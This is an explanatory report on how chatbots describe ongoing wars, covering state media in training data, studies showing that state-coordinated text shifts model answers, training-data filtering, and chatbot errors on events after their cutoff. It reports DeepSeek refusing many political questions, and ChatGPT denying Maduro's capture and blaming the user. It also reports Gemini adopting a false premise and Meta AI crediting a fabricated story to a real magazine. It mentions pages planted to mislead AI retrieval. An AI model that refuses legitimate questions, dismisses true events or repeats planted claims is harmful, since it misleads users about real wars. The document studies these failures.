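# How chatbots should describe ongoing wars when most of the evidence comes from the warring sides

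## How the warring sides come to write what a chatbot reads

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude answers questions using a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous collection of text and uses them to write new text. It can describe an ongoing war only from what people have published about it, and much of that comes directly or indirectly from the belligerents, the states or armed groups fighting the war. Belligerents decide which reporters reach the front, punish some kinds of reporting and brief the journalists who remain. They also count their own dead and publish in many languages. In this report, "record" means all the published text, figures and images about a war that a chatbot can learn from or look up.

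Newspapers have always had the difficulty of relying on the warring sides for evidence. But a person who opens a defence ministry's website knows whose account it is, while a chatbot can blend that account with several others in one paragraph. Whether the reader can still tell the accounts apart depends on what happens at each step between the war and the chatbot's answer.

### Access, censorship and counting

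In Gaza, Israel influences coverage mainly by controlling journalists' access. On 18 October 2026, a year into a ceasefire, the Israeli government told the High Court that journalists should still not enter the territory without a military escort. The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign journalists still cannot enter Gaza without military escort, Israel says* reports that the state cites continuing security risks and has offered the judges a classified explanation. The Foreign Press Association, which brought the case, replies that an escorted visit cannot replace a reporter's own choice of where to go and whom to interview, and that international aid workers already move about inside Gaza. The court rejected an earlier petition in January 2024, finding no automatic right of entry.

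Few foreign reporters have joined even the escorted trips. The association's lawyer told the court in October 2025 that only eight of its journalists had done so since the war began, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025), a press-freedom organisation that had filed a brief supporting the association. CPJ (2026) found that visits since the ceasefire have restricted reporters' movement and curated their interactions, and that the military has reviewed their work before publication. Palestinian journalists do report from inside the territory, but Hamas, the other belligerent, governed it when the war began.

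Russia uses criminal law to control reporting on the war in Ukraine. Two laws of 4 March 2022 set penalties of up to 15 years in prison for "false information" about the armed forces, and the authorities forbade journalists to call the war a war or an invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Criminalizes Independent War Reporting, Anti-War Protests* (2022) describes the laws. At least two independent Russian outlets responded by deleting everything they had published about the war. Those reports are lost to chatbots as well as to Russian readers, since a chatbot cannot learn from or look up a deleted page unless somebody kept a copy.

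Ukraine also restricts reporters. In March 2023, two army commands introduced a system of zones and closed the most dangerous "red" zones to journalists altogether. The head of a Ukrainian press-freedom group objected that "all the frontline is closed", as the Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *New Ukrainian army regulations limit reporters' access to frontlines* (2023). The current rules, in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Frequently Asked Questions*, allow work in red zones as an exception, at the request of the ministry or the General Staff. A press officer's refusal is much milder than a prison sentence, but both reduce the amount of text about the front that neither army has shaped.

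War coverage often relies on the armies' own figures. *Report warns combined casualties in Russia's war on Ukraine*, an Associated Press story (Hrabchuk, 2026), covers one January night of drone attacks with a statement from each side. The Ukrainian air force said that Russia had sent 146 strike drones and that it had stopped 103 of them. The Russian defence ministry said that it had destroyed 75 Ukrainian drones. The story carefully attributes each number, but all these figures come from the warring sides.

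News agencies then spread such figures. Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform, publishes in eight languages. Its bulletin for 4 December 2026, *На фронті за добу сталися 178 зіткнень, найгарячіший*, counts 178 clashes that day and calls the Russian troops "invaders" and "the enemy". Agencies like this are state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. Some keep editorial independence, while others print what officials want. State media in countries outside the fighting also spread the warring sides' figures. On 26 November 2026 Turkey's state agency, Anadolu, published in English the latest death toll from the Gaza Health Ministry, which is part of the Hamas-run administration. Its report, *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*, attributes the figure of 74,772 to the ministry. In the same sentence, the agency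 calls the war "genocidal" without attributing the word to anyone.

### Four days of television in May 2025

A false account can spread fast without any state outlet behind it, as happened during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India struck on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missile fire until 10 May.

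On the night of 8 May, several large Indian news channels announced that the Indian Navy had destroyed the port of Karachi, Pakistan's largest city. Others reported that Indian forces had attacked or taken Islamabad, that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had surrendered and that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest. None of this had happened. *Indian News Outlets On Misreporting Spree Over Indo-Pak Conflict*, by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, goes through the claims channel by channel. The Karachi Port Trust told BOOM that the port was working normally, and an editor at the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said its local reporters had found no sign of an attack. BOOM traced footage that two Bengali-language channels had presented as Karachi to an air crash in Philadelphia that January. Das and K.B. reported for The New York Times that the Indian Navy later said it had been ready to attack Karachi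 but had not done so.

Falsehoods also came from the Pakistani side, and by one account those came first. BOOM's managing editor, Jency Jacob, recalled in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025) that Pakistani accounts on X posted a surge of fake videos of strike sites in the early hours of 7 May. Pakistani media presented old pictures of crashed fighter planes as Indian jets that Pakistan had just hit, according to the magazine SAAG. Fact Crescendo's *Facts Are Among The First Casualties Of The India-Pakistan War* (2025) found fabrications in both countries' media. Deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) showed Sharif admitting defeat and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, apologising to Pakistan.

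*Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (Global Voices, 2026) summarises a Washington Post inquiry that helps explain how the Karachi story got on air. The inquiry found that news anchors had received unverified "leaks" from WhatsApp groups with government ties, and that retired officers in the studio lent the claims authority. One Indian security official told the Post anonymously that spreading misinformation was a deliberate tactic. Jacob gives a more ordinary explanation, that the channels had little official information and a huge audience waiting. The two explanations are compatible, but a single unnamed official is weak evidence of a plan. In public, the Indian government's own fact-checking accounts contradicted some of the footage, and its official briefing did not mention a naval attack.

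Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) records that some outlets retracted stories and apologised after fact-checkers challenged them. According to SAAG, one anchor took nearly 12 hours to apologise, and by then some newspapers had printed the story. Meanwhile, India ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts within the country. It also blocked the independent site The Wire for about a day, until the site took down an article reporting a Pakistani claim about a downed jet.

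Most of the channels at fault were private companies, so a chatbot that distrusted only state media would have accepted the Karachi story.

### From the question to the answer

During those days, people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether the television reports about Karachi were true. The question "Did the Indian Navy attack Karachi?" is a good example to follow because the answer is clear now but wasn't that night.

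Training shapes part of a chatbot's answer long before anyone asks the question. Developers train a model on text collected up to a certain date, called the training cutoff. A model with a 2024 cutoff may well have learned that the Indian Navy attacked Karachi in 1971, but it cannot have learned anything about 2025 from that text. A model with a later cutoff may have been trained on that year's false reports, the fact-checks and much argument over both. Training pushes a model towards wording that is common in its training text, so one side's account can enter the answer through repetition alone. Readers cannot trace a sentence in the answer back to the pages that made it likely.

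The text about a war differs from one language to another. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, proposes that belligerents push competing accounts into their own and other languages, developers train on that text, and the model then leans differently depending on the language of the question. Three current models did lean differently when Chupilkin put the same statements about Ukraine to them in 112 languages. Other researchers have found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets, which makes the proposed explanation plausible. But Chupilkin acknowledges not having traced any particular account from a publisher through the training text to an answer.

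A chatbot answers a question either from its training alone or by retrieval, which means looking up web pages or documents when the question is asked and writing the answer from them. To answer questions about Karachi on the night of 8 May 2025, a chatbot had to search, because no model had been trained on events a few hours old. A chatbot that skips the search can describe an older crisis just as confidently, and the user may not notice that it looked nothing up. A chatbot that does search has to turn the question into search terms, and "Why did the navy destroy Karachi port?" will tend to bring back pages containing that claim.

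Then the search system ranks what it finds. On that night a search would have met a data void, a subject on which little reliable material exists, so that unreliable pages dominate the results. The channels had filled the web with "breaking" reports within minutes. BOOM published its article at 11:18 in the evening of 9 May, about a day later. In between, the reliable material amounted to a denial from the port and whatever individual fact-checkers had managed to post. Search results also leave no gap where a page is missing, so a chatbot that looked for The Wire's article after its removal would have had no sign that it had ever existed. (Some publishers go further and plant pages for AI systems to find.)

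Some companies respond by not answering. For many queries about breaking news, Google shows links to news stories instead of an AI Overview, the summary it places above search results. It still shows AI Overviews for background questions about the same events.

In the last step, the model receives the question together with passages from the retrieved pages and writes a reply. Attribution (who made a claim, when, and on what evidence) is the information most easily lost here. For example, a one-line summary of Anadolu's sentence on Gaza could easily drop "according to the ministry" but keep the number and the adjective. The chatbot would then be stating a belligerent's count and a news agency's verdict as its own. It can also adopt Ukrinform's word "invaders", or the Kremlin's term for its invasion of Ukraine, "special military operation", which Russian outlets use under threat of prosecution.

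The fact-checker Uzair Rizvi told the Reuters Institute that in May 2025 Grok "frequently returned hallucinated or outdated responses" and so lent credibility to the false reports. This is one experienced observer's impression, and no count supports it. One would expect both faults from the steps above.

### How many people ask

The best figures on chatbot use for news come from the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The 2026 edition surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that one respondent in ten had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called it their main source. The weekly share was 17% in the youngest age group and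 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* notes that growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while use was not rising in the United Kingdom and the United States.

Only a minority of people use chatbots for news so far, but a third of them ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which bears directly on war reporting. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of non-users.

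In the 27 markets where the institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from an AI answer to the original story, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap looks worse than it is, because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news at all. Among those users the share is a little under half, and they were more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify something. People tend to overstate such habits when reporting their own behaviour, but even by these figures, more than half of users do not regularly open the source and so miss whatever the answer leaves out.

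### Four aims, and a case where two of them conflict

A good answer about an ongoing war should match the best evidence available on the day, attribute claims that rest on one party's word, and state its uncertainty so that a reader can tell a firm finding from an estimate or a guess. It should also give every asker the same facts, even if the wording differs between, for example, Russian and Ukrainian. Chupilkin points out that people may take a chatbot's answer for an independent assessment without knowing whose perspectives went into it, and will expect it to stay the same when only the language changes.

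These aims usually support each other, but not always. Suppose someone asks how many Russian soldiers have died in Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry last gave a figure, just under 6,000, in September 2022. The Kremlin's spokesman said in January 2026 that only the ministry was authorised to provide information on losses. A chatbot that replies "According to the Russian defence ministry, just under 6,000" quotes its source accurately but badly misleads the person who asked. Journalists at the independent Russian outlet Mediazona, working with the news site Meduza, have since analysed death records that hackers took from Russia's state statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) counts at least 490,000 soldiers whose deaths the authorities had registered by the end of September 2026, and estimates the true number at around 700,000.

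The two figures differ partly because the ministry's covers about seven months of war and Mediazona's covers fifty-five. Adding the date would make the official number less misleading, but it still wouldn't answer the question. Replying only "around 700,000" would also mislead, because it leaves out that the number is an estimate and that the files came from Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Mediazona trusts the data because it agrees with other evidence, including the outlet's own list of named dead, the national register of inheritance cases and the agency's earlier published statistics.

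Ukraine's official count raises the same problem on a smaller scale. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2026 that at least 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died on the battlefield, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Over 206,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*. An American think tank had put the number at up to 140,000 by the end of 2025. In both cases, a chatbot gives a better answer if it starts with the best-supported figure, explains who worked it out and how, and then gives the government's number with its date.

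## Choosing training text when much of it is state media

What a language model learns about a war depends first on the text its developer gathers for training. Developers usually start from a web crawl, a copy of much of the public web that a program builds by following links from page to page. Nobody can read a whole crawl, so developers write rules about which pages to keep and how often the model will see them. Those rules affect how much of the text about a war comes from the warring sides' media outlets.

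### How much state media a web crawl contains

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of English training text, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. They began with State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. A language model suggested web addresses for the outlets, which the researchers checked by hand. They then pulled every page with a matching address from the two collections, which gave them 118 million articles from 136 countries, in 114 languages.

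In 2013, 39% of the English state-media pages came from editorially controlled outlets such as Russia's RT, and most of the rest came from independent ones such as the BBC. By mid-2025 the controlled share had reached 93%. Most of the rise came in two jumps, for which Li and colleagues suggest different causes. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. In 2024 independent pages fell several-fold, probably because publishers had begun to block web crawlers. Blocking crawlers protects a public broadcaster's work, but it also means that more of the remaining text comes from governments that are happy to have their articles copied.

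The 93% figure depends partly on how the database grades outlets. The researchers applied the 2025 grades to every year. In 2025 the database moved the US agency that runs Voice of America from "independent" to "controlled", so all of that agency's older articles count as controlled too. With the 2022 grades, the share still rises steeply, from 33% to 82%.

State media of both kinds make up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The researchers did not calculate the share among news pages alone, which must be higher because a crawl also includes shops, recipes and football forums. The overall share is much higher in some other languages: 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 7.8% of Belarusian and 5.3% of Arabic, compared with 1.0% of Russian and 0.8% of Ukrainian.

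The parties to the fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Kashmir supply very unequal amounts:

| Country, as the database lists it | English state-media pages | Pages in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 8.26 million | 6.22 million |
| Pakistan | 185,000 | 2,547 |
| Ukraine | 160,000 | 335,000 |
| Palestine | 29,100 | 32,600 |
| Israel | 12 | 10,000 |

India is missing because its state media work mainly through radio and television. The count of 12 pages for Israel leaves out the country's private newspapers, so it doesn't show that English training text lacks Israeli accounts. The same count would also have missed most of the Indian channels behind the Karachi story.

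### Two wordings for Crimea

Li and colleagues then examined controlled outlets from Russia and Ukraine. Their sample had 215,984 English articles from the Russian side and 4,066 from the Ukrainian side, or about 53 to one. RT alone supplied 105,579. All but 17 of the Ukrainian articles came from one agency, Ukrinform. In the countries' own languages, the numbers were much closer, at 31,000 for Russia and 17,951 for Ukraine.

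A language model extracted factual statements from each article and rewrote them to make sense on their own, and the researchers sorted them into topics. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained only statements from Russian outlets, many of them about matters far from Ukraine, such as the Libyan civil war. In the native-language articles, 236 of 247 topics had statements from both sides. Readers of English state media therefore find Russian accounts of events around the world but few Ukrainian accounts of anything outside Ukraine.

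Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements in most English topics on Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014. One Russian statement reads "The Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia in March." A Ukrainian one reads "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula in early 2014." Both describe the same event, but "rejoined" implies that Crimea belonged to Russia all along. The two sides' accounts of a 2018 naval clash also differ. In the Russian account, Ukrainian gunboats illegally crossed Russia's maritime border, while in the Ukrainian one, Russian ships fired on three Ukrainian vessels and seized them.

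Repetition on this scale is worrying, but it doesn't show that any model has learned to write "rejoined", since most English text about Crimea comes from outside state media. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, models' answers did shift towards a country's territorial claims when the models retrieved its state media.

### Six studies that follow state text into a model

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether state-controlled text changes a model's answers. Most of the work concerns China, and none of it a war. But it examines the steps between a government's text and a chatbot's answer, which Chupilkin's comparison of languages on Ukraine could not do.

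The first study searched 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection, for text resembling state media. The researchers collected news articles that follow an official Chinese script and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. They split these articles and the CulturaX documents into runs of five words, and counted a document as a match if its runs were similar enough to those of a state article. The project's page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share can be much larger for a single political subject. Among documents that mention the party's plenums, its major leadership meetings, the match rate peaked at 24%.

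Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. The wording had spread to other pages, so a count by web address, like that of Li and colleagues, would miss it there.

AI companies could have removed such text before training, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised it. Researchers gave each model the first half of each of 2,000 distinctive phrases, 1,000 from state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, and had it continue them. The original models completed 3–10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general ones. If a model can finish a phrase almost word for word, the phrase was very probably in its training data, although not necessarily from a government site.

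The third study was an experiment, and it gives the only direct evidence of cause. The researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on scripted state articles, other articles from state-controlled media, or general Chinese web text. They compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of the original model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in roughly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The model wrote that China was autocratic before the extra training and democratic afterwards.

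*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and that the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Some of the shift therefore comes simply from training on more Chinese text. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. Russian and Ukrainian share most of their letters, so a similar effect between them is plausible. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers who ran this experiment urge caution about it, because recently added documents influence a model more. The same articles might have much less effect if they were scattered through trillions of words.

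The fourth and fifth studies put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine people, who did not know which answer came from which language, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. When language models were the judges, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus (Fortune, 2026). Questions from real users showed the same pattern. On questions unrelated to China, the human judges' choices were no different from chance, which rules out the Chinese answers simply being warmer about everything.

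These audits show that changing the language changes the answer, but they cannot show that state media is the reason. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's home region affects its training data, languages and moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate these influences. Comparing one model's answers in two languages removes the differences between companies, but not any difference in how the company moderates each language.

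The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each with a main language spoken mostly within its borders. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably the models described its government in its main language compared with English. For countries with a free press, there was little difference between the two languages. This is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and countries with an unfree press may differ from the others in many ways. The study also excludes languages that many countries share, such as Arabic, so it provides little evidence about Gaza.

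The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared companies had retired most of the models in it. The researchers therefore repeated their commercial-model tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of them still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, according to the project's *Model Audit*. The link with press freedom also held. A model that leans the same way in both languages would show no gap, so the researchers added a *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares nine models within each language.

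Newer models also completed more of the memorised phrases, but part of that increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the new models were explicitly instructed to continue the text and were allowed longer replies. Scoring is now based on the best match anywhere in a reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with general ones within each model is more reliable.

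The reruns also affect the 37-country results by dropping every question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content. DeepSeek's refusals may themselves be a form of state influence, which the reruns leave out.

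### Filtering: what TildeOpen removed

A developer can leave state media text as it is, or reduce its influence by removing some of it, changing how often the model sees it, or labeling it with its source. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, removed some of this text for TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters.

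One filter removes entire websites, whatever their language. It covers outlets under European Union sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted, and a network that mass-produces pro-Russian articles. The company considers complying with the sanctions and restrictions a legal duty, not an editorial choice.

The other filter applies only to Russian. A statistical method sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by which words tend to occur together. The team then deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the laws of March 2022 make public opposition to the war a crime. What people there publish about the war therefore reflects the law more than it reflects their opinions. The team sees no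 such problem in its other languages, whose media allow a range of views.

This is a good reason to distrust the text, but deleting by subject is a crude remedy because it sorts documents by their words and ignores who wrote them. Mediazona and Meduza publish in Russian about the war, so such a filter would probably delete their count of Russia's dead along with the state's propaganda. It would probably also delete what Ukrainians write about the war in Russian.

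### Two objections to filtering

Critics can object that filtering replaces one side's dominance with the other's. TildeOpen's topic filter is open to this objection because it removes Russian-language text about the war but keeps Ukrainian-language text about it, including whatever the Ukrainian government has published. Ukraine's media are much freer than Russia's, but the Ukrainian army also keeps reporters away from parts of the front. Leaving Russia's denials out of the training text doesn't make a model less accurate about whether Russia invaded Ukraine. But the model's answers about how many drones each side shot down would be based mostly on text from Ukraine and its supporters.

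The objection is much weaker against removing state websites from English text. Russian articles outnumber Ukrainian ones 53 to 1, so deleting RT, TASS and Sputnik would still leave Ukrinform with far less weight than they have now. Most of the remaining text about the war would come from news agencies, newspapers and other writers outside both governments.

Applying the same rule to both sides can have very unequal effects, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose a developer removed every outlet that State Media Monitor grades as controlled. In English, this would remove all of Russia's state media and 97.9% of Ukraine's pages. It would also remove Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds and which has reported at length on the war in Gaza, but keep Israel's private newspapers.

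The other objection is that a model cannot report a party's statements if they weren't in its training text. A chatbot should be able to explain what the Russian government says about the war, including the parts that are false. Removing the government's own sites doesn't prevent that, because other outlets quote the government. The Associated Press story about a night of drone attacks attributes a figure to the Russian ministry, so a model trained on the story can learn both the claim and who made it. The training text would still lack statements that no outside reporter quoted, but retrieval can supply some of them when a user asks about a particular statement.

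Only 12% of matching Chinese documents came from known government or news sites, which also weakens this objection. If Russian state text has spread in the same way, blocking official sites would leave most of it in the training data. The model would then lose less knowledge than critics fear, but the filter would also remove less of the slant than supporters hope. Filtering by topic is riskier for the model's knowledge because it also deletes other outlets' reports of what the government said.

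TildeOpen's results don't settle either objection. The team did not test the model for political bias, and it lacked the resources to train a second version without the filters. It acknowledges that such strict filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. A developer could run a smaller test by further training two copies of a small model, one on a collection of war coverage and the other on the same collection without one party's statements, and then asking both to describe each party's position. Waight and colleagues needed only 6,400 documents to produce a clear shift, so an experiment of that size might be enough.

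### Reweighting, labelling or leaving the text in

Reweighting changes how often a text appears in training. TildeOpen's team did this for languages, showing the model text in its smaller languages up to 2.5 times and giving the languages roughly equal shares at the beginning and end of training. A developer could do the same for outlets, but repetition alone cannot close a gap as large as the one between Russian and Ukrainian state media. If each were shown 2.5 times, Ukraine's 4,066 English articles would count as about 10,000, still one for every 21 Russian ones. More repetition makes a model more likely to memorise the text, and TildeOpen's team set its limit with that risk in mind.

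Most of the correction would therefore have to come from training the model on fewer Russian articles. Equal amounts of text from two governments would still not add up to an accurate account, so it makes more sense to reduce both and use a larger share of independent reporting.

Removing repeated articles would be a good start. FineWeb's developers removed duplicate pages within each crawl but not between crawls, so the dataset can contain the same article several times. Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy of each page, which cut their English state-media articles by almost three-quarters, from 79 million to 21 million. A developer could do the same without judging whose account is true. FineWeb's developers found that removing repeats across the entire collection made their models worse, so it would be wiser to remove them only from state media.

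A developer could keep the text and label it, starting each document with a line that names the outlet, its country and who controls it. The model might then learn "rejoined" as the wording of a Russian state agency and "annexed" as that of a Ukrainian one, and attribute each when it answers. Li and colleagues have published such details for all 118 million articles, but they did not train a model on the labelled text, and it is not known whether the labels would affect its answers. Copies on other websites would carry the same wording without a label. The five-word matching that Waight and colleagues used could find many of those copies, and a developer could then label or remove them.

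Leaving everything in takes the least work and keeps both sides' statements available to the model. But publishers who block crawlers have already changed what the collection contains, so this choice isn't neutral.

A developer choosing text about a war would probably do best to delete only the sites that the law forbids or that exist to plant articles. The developer could then remove duplicates of the warring sides' other articles and label what remains. This would keep Russian-language reporting like Mediazona's.

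## Answering about events after the training cutoff

A war that starts after the training cutoff isn't in the training text, however carefully the developer chose it. The model can still write fluently about such a war because it has learned about the countries, their leaders and their earlier fighting. When journalists and researchers tested chatbots on new conflicts in 2025 and 2026, some answers denied that the event had happened or confused it with an older one. Others gave out-of-date facts or accepted whatever the user had assumed.

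### Four mistakes about new events

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am US Eastern time, WIRED asked several chatbots why this had happened, using the free default versions, as most people do, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, adds that ChatGPT blamed the user's "confusion" on such things as sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's Gemini did not.

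A milder form of denial is to discuss a real war as a possibility. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on 8 April. In March the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions related to the war, in English and in Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that Gemini's English answers named the war and mentioned American casualties, while its Persian answers described what US involvement "will most likely include" if a conflict broke out.

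ADL doesn't say how many of the Persian answers didn't account for the war. It also reports 800 answers, although asking four chatbots eight questions ten times in two languages would produce 640. Still, the answers it published are hard to explain unless the chatbots relied on their training alone.

A chatbot can also mistake a new event for part of an earlier round of fighting. A model trained up to the end of 2025 would have learned about Israel's strikes on Iran that June, but nothing about the war of 2026. The best-documented mix-ups involve images. In June 2025 the American public broadcaster NPR (2025) showed ChatGPT and Gemini a picture that supposedly came from the fighting between Israel and Iran. Both correctly said it did not, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT about a video of a fire in Glasgow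 that people had shared online as footage of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT dated the video to 26 October 2024 and credited it to an Israeli news outlet.

Perplexity relied on outdated facts in an answer about Venezuela. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) quotes it as stating that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". That was accurate for late 2025, but the question was about January 2026, and Perplexity also suggested that the user had probably fallen for misinformation.

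Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake and believe the user too readily. For Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war*, a reviewer asked how "the 2025 fall of President Assad in Syria" had affected Iran. Assad fell in December 2024, but Gemini repeated the wrong year and added a month, June. The reviewer blamed Gemini for inventing the date without mentioning that the question had supplied the year. All three chatbots rejected an invented "Geneva Accord" in the same test, but that question hinted at the answer with the words "If this accord does not exist".

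A chatbot has to look up events after its training cutoff, because training can't stop it from denying real events without making it more likely to accept false ones. Maduro's capture and the Geneva Accord are equally unfamiliar to a model trained before 2026, since neither appears in its training text. If a developer trains the model to reject unfamiliar events more firmly, it will answer "That didn't happen" more often. If the developer trains it to trust users, it will invent more dates for events that never happened.

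### When to search

WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagree and blame ChatGPT for searching the web inconsistently. When they asked it the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

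Searching uses computing power and slows the answer, so chatbots use an automatic router to decide, based on the question and its context, whether to search. Companies don't disclose how their routers work, as Columbia Journalism Review points out. Perplexity's spokesman told WIRED that its system had flagged the question about Maduro as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. This approach is poorly suited to news, because true reports from a war often sound made up.

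A chatbot that searches only when it seems unsure won't search when it is confidently wrong. Whether it searches may also depend on the language. ADL extracted nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. ADL didn't establish why, but searching in English and not in Persian would explain the difference.

Two experiments indicate roughly how much searching helps. *CANDY* (2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on claims from Chinese misinformation. Without the web, it correctly judged 78% of claims from before its cutoff and 71% of later ones. Each set had only 70 claims, so the gap is about five claims. People who could consult GPT-4o with web retrieval did better, and their accuracy differed less between earlier and later claims. The most accurate group scored 87.7% on the earlier claims and 86.7% on the later ones.

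In the other experiment, *CAAFC* (2026), the model Llama 3.3 judged claims using retrieved evidence. It was right about 91% of the 196 claims that had appeared after its release, nearly the same as for older claims. But these claims came from a collection of published fact-checks, so somebody had already checked them. Retrieval can make up for the cutoff when a reliable answer exists online, but for a fresh report from a war, there often isn't one yet.

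A chatbot should search every time it is asked about an ongoing war, however confident the model is. A router can decide by subject, so that a question about who holds a town today always triggers a search, but one about the Indian Navy's 1971 attack on Karachi need not. Some of these searches will be unnecessary, and they add some delay. More answers will also rely on search results, which can include pages planted to mislead AI systems.

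### Dating what the search finds

A chatbot first has to recognise that a question may concern something after its cutoff. Developers can supply today's date with every question, so that the model can compare it with the cutoff. A death toll, a front line or the name of a defence minister may have changed since then, and an event's absence from the training text is no evidence that it didn't happen. Once the chatbot has searched, it should date each fact it reports. The date the fact describes matters most, because an article published this morning may repeat last month's count.

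Suppose a war kills 60 people a day, and a chatbot takes the death toll from a page that is 40 days old. Even if the toll was right when it was published, it is now 40 × 60 = 2,400 too low. If the model instead recalls a toll from training text that is a year old, it is 21,900 too low. If the chatbot dates the figure, readers can see that it is old and estimate how far off it might be.

Dates matter for statements as well as numbers. On 30 March 2026, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that American aims in the Iran war were exactly those President Donald Trump set out on 28 February. In QOSHE's *4 AI chatbots tried to fact-check Rubio on Iran. They couldn’t agree* (2026), a columnist asked four chatbots whether this was true and got four different answers. A useful reply would quote what officials said on each date and let the reader compare.

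The chatbot should also say early in its answer what nobody yet knows. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a July 2026 test that included a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI credited the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse an answer that repeats disinformation first.

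### The first hours

Searching helps least just after an attack, when many people want to know what happened. The Atlantic, quoted in beSpacific's *the information war will be fought through chatbots*, reports that users were questioning Grok about footage from Venezuela hours before Trump announced Maduro's capture. A search at that point would have found no official statement.

The warring sides usually make claims before independent reporters can check them. A ministry can issue a statement within minutes, but a reporter has to reach the place, match a video to a street or wait for a satellite picture. BOOM's article on the false Karachi reports took about a day. In the meantime, news sites copy the statements, so a chatbot that finds the same claim on thirty pages may have found thirty copies of one press release, and more searching doesn't solve this.

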